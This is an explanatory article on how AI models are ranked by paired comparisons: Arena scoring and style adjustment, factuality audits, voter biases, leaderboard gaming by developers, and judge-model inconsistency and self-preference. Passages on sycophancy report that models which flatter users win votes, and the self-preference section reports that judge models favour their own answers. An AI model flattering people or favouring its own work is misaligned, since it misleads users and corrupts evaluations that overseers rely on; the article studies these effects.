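Suppose voters choose model A over model B 64% of the time. The odds are 0.64 ÷ 0.36, or 1.78, and the gap between their scores is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or 100 points. If voters also choose B over model C 64% of the time, B is 100 points ahead of C, which puts A 200 points ahead of C. The predicted odds for A against C are then 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16, so A should win 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two. With many models, the software finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

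This method needs far fewer votes than comparing every possible pair, but it assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could represent that. A lead can also seem more decisive than it is. With a gap of 100 points, voters would still choose the lower-ranked model more than a third of the time.

The calculation uses only which model won each comparison, so a model that wins 60% of its comparisons with another gets a 70-point lead, whether voters chose it for its accuracy or its length.

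### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena tries to separate some of these reasons. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four differences between paired answers to the score calculation: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, published the method on 28 August 2024. The software estimates how much each difference affects votes across the whole site, together with the models' scores.

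Suppose A is 100 points ahead of B, but its answers are usually longer. If the extra length alone accounts for 70 of those points, the adjusted lead is only 30 points. A would then be expected to win about 54% of the time if the two models' answers were equally long.

Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting much less. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

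The adjustment does not distinguish padding from useful detail. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves. They call their analysis observational and say that randomised trials would be needed to measure the effect of style itself.

Evidence from France suggests that adjusted rankings are no better as a guide to ability. The French government runs compar:IA, a voting site where people chat with two unnamed models and choose between them. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). They estimated how each of several features of an answer relates to winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation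 in a feature between the two answers, and the last column shows the result for two otherwise level models.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate between otherwise level models |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Each of these effects is small in a single vote, but they add up in the ranking because each model's answers consistently share similar features. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On 27 July 2026, the narrower adjustment used on compar:IA's public leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

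Zilinskas and colleagues compared the new ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use votes, such as the GPQA science questions. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less with all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. The benchmarks did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so they can't show whether the largest moves were improvements. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the rankings with and without this adjustment, because bold text may sway voters on its own or may be more common in models that also write better answers. To find out which, a researcher would have to show people the same content with different formatting.

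### Arena's check of two million claims

Arena later began to measure accuracy directly. On 14 July 2026, it published *Factuality in the Arena*, an audit of more than 2 million claims that models had made in conversations on the site. About 1.3 million came from ordinary text conversations and 700,000 from ones where the models could search the web.

Arena randomly sampled about 130,000 comparisons from text conversations and 40,000 from search. It split each response into single claims and kept those that were objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. For example, it would keep a claim that a president is 82 years old but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth was already known.

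By this measure, 87% of claims in text conversations and 89% in search conversations were true. The average text response contained five claims. If errors occurred independently, about half of five-claim responses would contain no false claims (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in responses to hard questions, so the actual share is likely higher.

Arena decided which response in a pair was more factual by comparing the average probabilities of their claims. A response without any checkable claims tied with one whose claims were true overall and beat one whose claims were false. Across models, the resulting factuality scores had only a weak positive relation to preference scores. According to Arena, the two can differ because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but wins few votes, while a long response full of facts may look thorough but contain more errors. Voters generally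 preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

Arena now offers an optional ranking in which factuality has a default weight of 25% and votes make up the rest. Arena argues that rewarding good style is legitimate because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, and that the main concern is style that hides errors. Measuring errors addresses that concern more directly than adjusting for length.

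Because AI models did the checking, the 87% is an estimate, and Arena gives no error rate for it. Checkers that share a misconception with the model they are checking would pass the false claims it leads to. Checkers might also reject true claims that are hard to find online. The averages weight all claims equally, so a savings plan with one false statement about the ISA limit and nine true ones about funds would score about 90%. The plan could score higher if it used the £25,000 figure without stating the limit, since there might then be no false claim to extract.

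Arena also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and the audit launched a new feature of its ranking. The finding that votes are a poor guide to factuality is awkward for a company built on votes, which makes it more credible, but it also supports the case for the new feature. The exact figures are provisional until someone without a stake in the result has checked a sample of the claims by hand.

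### How much accuracy counts with voters

Voters do take accuracy into account, even though the two scores are only weakly related. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of both responses in each Arena comparison from 0 to 10. Accuracy had a larger effect on votes than anything else they measured, but most of that effect came from very inaccurate responses. The table shows what their estimates imply for a voter with average tastes choosing between otherwise identical responses.

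| Comparison | How often the voter chooses the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 9 | 53% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 5 | 62% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 3 | 79% |
| One standard deviation longer, same accuracy | 60% |

Voters usually reject a response that is mostly wrong, but they are much less likely to penalise a mostly correct one for containing a mistake. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, a response one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. That extra length sways the average voter more than the difference between an accuracy of 7 and a perfect score, so the longer, flawed response would win slightly more than half the time.

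An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight. That figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate responses, and some of these users may seem indifferent only because GLM 5.2 scored the responses' accuracy wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample and put 81% of the responses in the same accuracy band (low, middling or high) as GLM 5.2 had. The votes date from 2024 and 2025, when models made more errors than they do now.

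These results are compatible with Arena's audit because Arena compared whole models, while Fradkin and colleagues compared individual responses. In their data, differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was among responses from the same model. So voters can favor the more accurate of two responses even when the most popular models are not the most accurate overall.

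Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, takes a much harsher view of Arena's voters. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, they preferred an answer that misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz* to one that placed it correctly.

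The examples show that voters sometimes choose a false answer over a true one, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't say how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won or how it treated ties. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, voters declared a tie in 17% of votes and rejected both responses in another 15%. A reviewer who always picked a winner would disagree with all of these votes, 32% of the total, even if they agreed with every other vote. When a question is a matter of taste, disagreeing with a vote also doesn't show that the vote was wrong. Surge AI therefore claims more than it has shown when it gives the result the heading "52% Wrong". It also competes with Arena's unpaid voters by selling evaluations from people it selects and pays.

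### Why readers choose wrong answers

The simplest reason is that readers often can't tell that an answer is wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment on questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine in which participants gave correct responses an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their trust in the incorrect responses fell sharply once they learned which were correct, so they evidently cared about accuracy but hadn't been able to judge it.

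Most errors in models' answers are hard to notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations in which people had chosen between models' answers. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions, but 12 contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Typical mistakes were slightly wrong numbers and invented book titles credited to real authors. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

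Readers who can't judge the content may take length as a sign of thoroughness. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined how people chose between two answers to research questions. A difference in length had an estimated effect of 21.4 points of win rate, while differences in content, as the researchers measured them, had no significant effect. People also preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. A wide range of sources may well indicate better research, but readers have to open the sources to know whether they support the answer.

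The evidence that confidence wins votes is weaker. Surge AI writes that "confidence beats accuracy" and attributes the vote in its cake-pan example to the answer's confident look. But Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tentative wording lowered a response's chance of winning only from 50% to about 47.5%, and that many users preferred it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants' trust fell slightly more after they learned the truth if the response had been shown with a high confidence level, as one would expect if that level had raised their expectations. Sounding sure probably wins some votes, but these studies suggest that it matters much less than length.

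Flattery has a clearer effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated responses from a model that affirmed their views 9% higher in quality than responses from one that did not, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. This happened both when people read about a hypothetical conversation and when they had a real one. Language models acting as judges favour flattering responses even more than people do, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025).

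People tend to choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not measurably more or less likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

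Knowing a subject helps people recognise a wrong answer, but feeling knowledgeable about it may not. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* was an expert on Italian comics and questioned the model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. In the information-search experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, people who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic, and people who trusted the chatbot more, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Scepticism and skill with digital tools helped people reach it.

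compar:IA's operators are frank about all this. The site invites visitors with the line "Don't trust the answers of a single AI", but Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe its ranking as indicative rather than definitive. They warn that longer, more confident or more emoji-filled answers may win when the information is no better, and that some users may not read both answers carefully. Comparing two answers can also hide what both leave out, including important facts. The voters choose themselves and probably have more interest in AI than most people, and they may avoid professional questions because the site can publish their prompts. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes. More votes would make the ranking more precise, but they would not correct any of these problems.

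### What happens when developers compete for votes

A public ranking gives developers a reason to produce what voters like. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models after a version of one of them, Maverick, had done very well on Arena. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking therefore got a different model from the one people had voted for. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned the leaderboard version for Arena's voters, and when asked what time it was, it produced bold text, emoji and a list of options, but no answer.

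A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of favouring large developers. The researchers found 27 unreleased models from Meta on the site before the Llama 4 release. A developer could test many versions privately, publish the one with the highest score and withdraw the rest. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they say their experience of submitting those models prompted the study. Arena disputed much of the paper.

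| Criticism from Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy lets favoured developers test many versions privately | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer may do this if there is capacity |
| Choosing the best of ten versions can add about 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with arbitrary settings, and the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then fades |
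| Two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052 | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary statistical noise |
| Open models receive too few comparisons | Open models account for 40.9% of the total, and the site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience |
| Training on Arena data improved a model's results by up to 112% | The test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge and no human votes |
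| Arena removed 205 of 243 public models without announcing it | Arena will mark retired models more clearly |

The two sides hardly disagree on the number of comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the data went to developers of closed models, which leaves 38.6% for open ones, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%. The much lower figure that Arena objected to, about 9%, leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully public. Arena is also right that ArenaHard does not measure human votes, though its prompts come from Arena. Training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

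Each side is partly right about private testing. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, about the same as in the experiment with two copies. By chance, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after the release gradually remove this error, as Arena says. The gain of 100 points depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about its size, giving about 50 points for 20 versions elsewhere in the paper.

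But when the versions do differ, the developer can find the one that voters like best, and more votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Nine other models scored between them, although the margins of error overlap here too. Arena considers it good that its votes help developers find their best models, which is reasonable if "best" means most liked. If voters overlook small errors and reward length, as the estimates from Fradkin and colleagues suggest, a developer who picks the winner of 27 versions may be selecting for length as much as for quality.

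Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this did not address the problem of developers choosing the best of many versions. He asked for a note beside each top score saying how many versions the developer had tried and how they had done. Arena has since adopted some safeguards. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and general-release versions are identical, which addresses what happened with Maverick. But developers may still test several versions privately, and the policy does not require anyone to publish the scores of those they drop.

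## Why the same pair of answers can get different verdicts

Suppose a reader compares two plans for the savings question and prefers one on Monday and the other on Thursday. This reader is inconsistent, because the verdict changed when nothing relevant had. A second reader picks the longer plan both times because it is longer. This reader is consistent but biased, since the verdicts lean the same way each time for a reason unrelated to quality, and will choose wrongly whenever the longer plan contains the mistake. Repeating the comparison exposes inconsistency but not bias.

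A model can be highly repeatable as a judge and still often be wrong, so a developer who checks only repeatability can overrate it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models, which are language models that choose between answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means that a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. But on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, it chose the right answer only 64.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for random guessing.

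### The same judge sees the same pair twice

People often change their minds about which of two model answers is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

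If people had a settled favourite in every pair but picked the other answer one time in five, two of their verdicts on the same pair would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, the same figure the study found. This calculation ignores ties, which participants could also choose. The study's figure is uncertain because so few people took part, but its pairs should have been easier to judge than most, since the researchers had selected ones with substantial differences.

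The reasons people give for a choice don't show that the choice is stable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 participants chose between AI responses. The researchers sometimes presented the response a participant had rejected as the one the participant had chosen. Some participants didn't notice the swap and justified the choice by citing features of the response they had rejected.

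Judge models repeat their verdicts more reliably. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four of them ten times on identical comparisons at temperature zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on only 0.13% of comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts. The figure was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the test. If the cloud service sometimes returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one, the true rates are higher.

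Gemini's changes of verdict were concentrated in about one comparison in eight. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, roughly as often as if ten runs had split eight to two or seven to three. Its top one, three and five models were still the same in every run, because the changes largely cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. But the two Sonnet judges' top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

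### The answers change places

A position effect is a change of verdict caused by the order of the answers. If a judge prefers the answer on the left both before and after the two are swapped, it has called each answer better than the other. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. Swapping the answers can therefore reveal an error without a reference answer.

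The order of the answers can make a judge inconsistent without making it favour one position overall. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and its verdict changes on 20. If it picked the first position both times on ten of these and the second position both times on the other ten, it picked each position in half of its verdicts. If it picked the first position both times on all 20, it picked that position in 60% of its verdicts.

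Until August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange listed human-written answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. It then switched to random order, which created a natural experiment on how order affects people's choices. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page.

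*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of six model answers per question, in both orders. In the harder half of the test, one model had written all six answers, so they were similar in quality. People's verdicts changed with the order in 33% of these pairs. People changed their verdicts about as often after three days, so much of this may be ordinary inconsistency. The best judge models in the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

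Newer judges still sometimes change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), which compared pieces of advice, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro kept the same verdict after a swap in 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. Some of the changes may have been between a preference and a tie. Norman and colleagues found that verdicts changed at a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

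The size of the effect depends heavily on how close the two options are. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), three judge models compared 20,000 pairs of finance questions in both orders and rated how clear each verdict was. The table shows how often the winner changed.

| How clear the judge called it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 27% | 33% | 44% |
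| Clear | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Very clear | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| All pairs | 11% | 14% | 21% |

Whether a judge model favours the first or second answer can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues had four judge models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles after making the summaries nearly equal in length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. Among its verdicts that changed, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary by 52 to 1 when the article came before the summaries, and the second by 3.6 to 1 when the article came after them. The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

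Which position a model favors can also depend on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When its verdict depended on the order of the texts, it chose the first one 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essay quality.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never changed its verdict in Ayyagari's reruns, can strongly favor the answer shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first summary in both orders in one. Ayyagari's main experiment always put the candidate model's answer second, so a bias like this would have recurred in every run without making Haiku's verdicts less repeatable.

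Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the judge's lean toward one position, but also makes real preferences look weaker. If a judge always picks the first text, each text gets exactly 50% of the verdicts. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose the model-written product description in 83% of the pairs where it picked the same text in both orders. Across all its verdicts, the share was only 63%, because position decided most of the pairs.

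Brocai and Becker argue that people exaggerate the importance of these effects, because they occur mostly on close pairs, where a wrong verdict changes a ranking little. In the readability test, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap on only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across their tests, ranking accuracy was clearly linked only to consistency on pairs that humans had placed far apart. These results are a good reason not to dismiss an inconsistent judge when it ranks many texts, but they are less reassuring for someone choosing between two similar answers, who has only one verdict.

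### Two judges see the same pair

Two people who read the same answers may prefer different ones. The percentage of pairs on which they agree is hard to interpret alone, because two people who chose at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

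Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks answer A half the time. By chance, both would pick A on 25% of pairs and both would pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater instead picked A 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06.

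In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.41, which is very close to the first example. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) and on science and technology (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Experts choosing the better of two research proposals in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) agreed even less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, a similar measure that works for more than two raters. These figures are in line with the 63% and 66% agreement between people that Feng and colleagues cite for two well-known datasets from 2023.

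Kappa can still mislead if it covers different pairs from the percentage beside it. Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement between a judge model and people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because with three equally common verdicts (A, B or a tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about ties.

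Judge models can disagree with one another even when each is consistent across repeated runs. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although some answers were cut off at a length limit, which may have affected these figures. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. Someone who reran only Gemini would have been too confident in the other four.

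### Verdicts that go in a circle

A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences don't identify a best answer, because each answer loses to one of the others.

A group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers to the savings question. The first cares most about accuracy, the second about brevity and the third about a friendly tone.

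| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about accuracy | A | B | C |
| Cares about brevity | B | C | A |
| Cares about tone | C | A | B |

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem. A single judge can produce the same cycle by applying a different standard to each pair, for example by comparing A and B on accuracy but B and C on brevity. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference and think it explains much of the inconsistency in judge models.

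Cycles are rare in the verdicts of recent judge models. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four mid-sized models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Gupta and Kumar stress that a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and up to two thirds did for fluency. These shares are higher because each document has 56 groups of three summaries, and a cycle in any one of them counts. One document had far more, with cycles in 30% of its groups.

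Zarei and colleagues looked only at verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped and found cycles in at most 1.7% of groups, though few groups had three such verdicts. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) found cycles in about 1% of 129,766 groups when models compared software licences on one clear criterion, how much each licence permits. Older judges did worse. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory verdicts in 4% to 8% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5, but no cycles in the overall comparisons between models after GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were averaged over many prompts and both answer orders.

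Higher figures often include ties. Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles in any of their six judges' verdicts, but in 4% to 29% of groups a judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, yet preferred one of A and C to the other. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, each difference may be too small to notice even though the difference between A and C is noticeable.

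There is less evidence on people. In the test by Feng and colleagues, six answers make 15 pairs, which give 30 verdicts when people see each pair in both orders. On the hard questions, an average of 6.5 verdicts had to change to make all 30 fit one ranking. For a third of the pairs, the verdict depended on the order. Each of those pairs needs one change, so they account for at least five of the 6.5 changes, leaving at most 1.5 per question for cycles and similar contradictions.

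### Judging answers together or one at a time

Even a careful reader may judge two answers differently when reading them separately rather than side by side. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed in four experiments with students that people's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see them together or apart. In a later experiment (Hsee, 1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware thought better of a set with 24 intact pieces than of one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which included the same 24 pieces.

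Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Without a comparison, few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that a plate is broken. When people see the sets side by side, they can easily compare the number of pieces and give it more weight. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) found that this explanation could account for reversals in many studies.

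Reading model answers side by side could help or harm the reader. A saver who reads one plan may not suspect the £25,000 figure, but a second plan that says £20,000 makes it stand out. Length also becomes easier to compare, whether or not the extra text is useful. Weaver and Garcia found in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* that people tend to average the merits of something they judge alone, but add them up when they compare it with something else. A mildly useful extra paragraph might therefore lower an answer's rating when someone reads it alone, yet help it win a side-by-side comparison.

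Nobody seems to have tested this directly on people reading model answers. Such a test would show some people both answers and others only one, and vary a feature that is hard to judge from one answer alone. The nearest evidence comes from judge models, and it is mixed. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, judge models predicted human preferences better when they saw both responses. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in how well models agreed with people when they judged responses together or separately.

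*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, comes closer to Hsee's reversal. Speech with richer content had no consistent advantage when the models scored recordings one at a time, but when they compared two, the richer one won 57% to 85% of the time. This fits the idea that comparison gives some features more weight, but it doesn't show that readers of text react the same way.

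### Which disagreements more votes can settle

More votes help when verdicts vary at random around a shared preference, because the variation averages out. They don't remove a bias that readers share, such as a preference for longer answers.

More votes don't resolve differences in what people want, either. Arena's users, for example, are divided over whether they like tables in responses. A million votes would measure that split precisely, but neither group could use the result to decide which response to choose.

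Agreement between raters doesn't show which of these is happening. Two people with identical tastes who each pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs. The experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4%, so random variation alone could have produced all their disagreement. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same experts twice. If the experts nearly always repeated their verdicts, they must have wanted different things or understood the question differently.

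Unclear instructions are easier to fix. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie while another preferred one of the answers. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The raters seem to have disagreed mainly about how much better an answer had to be before they should prefer it, which the instructions could have specified.

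Clearer criteria also make judge models more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had models write their own criteria before judging, order-dependent verdicts fell by 16%. Zarei and colleagues instead let judges call two summaries equal and asked them to reflect before choosing, which cut order-related disagreement by 44% to 65%.

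## What changes when a model does the comparing

Reading several long answers closely takes time, so people often have another model compare them. That model may score each answer, choose the best one, check another model's text for errors, or merge several answers into one, and each of these tasks can fail in a different way.

| Job | What the model can add | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an answer | Marks for thousands of answers that nobody has time to read | It accepts mistakes it would make itself |
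| Choosing between answers | Attention to differences a hurried reader would miss | It rewards length, formatting or its own style |
| Checking a text | Contradictions, slips and claims it knows to be false | It passes a false claim that looks plausible |
| Merging answers | One reply with useful points from each | It drops a correct minority answer or hides the disagreement |

### When a model deserves its own vote

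Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time isn't biased if they are better 70% of the time, so a fair test needs reference answers.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. The judge's answer is right and the rival's is wrong on 60 of them, and the reverse is true on the other 40. The judge correctly picks its own answer on 55 of the 60 and wrongly picks it on 15 of the 40. Those 15 votes could reflect self-preference, or the judge may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it got those questions wrong itself. To find out, a researcher replaces the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge still picks the wrong answer 13 times, only two of the 15 votes depend on who wrote the answer.

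Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran this test on 16 models and nine datasets, using the probability the judge gave to each verdict. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference was no greater than the judge's preference for another model's wrong answer, but this share varied widely.

| Judge and test | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
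|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of it on mathematics, MMLU and programming, although each figure comes from 50 or fewer wrong answers. The replacement answers could have been more or less convincing than the judge's own, but Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

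Summaries and advice have no reference answers, so researchers use other models' verdicts instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and Roytburg and colleagues reused those models' majority verdicts for their open-ended tests. None of the three was judging its own work, but they may share preferences with some of the models under test. A judge would then look fair if it agreed with those preferences and biased if it didn't.

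### Eight recent judges and the same medical answers

Most of the models in those tests date from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Eight models answered every question. Each model was then shown all eight answers, in random order and without names, and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers measured bias as the average place that the other seven models gave an answer, minus the place given by the model that wrote it.

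The last column gives the published differences. The two columns before it follow from those differences and from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
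| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This can change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 but would have finished behind it if no model had ranked its own answers.

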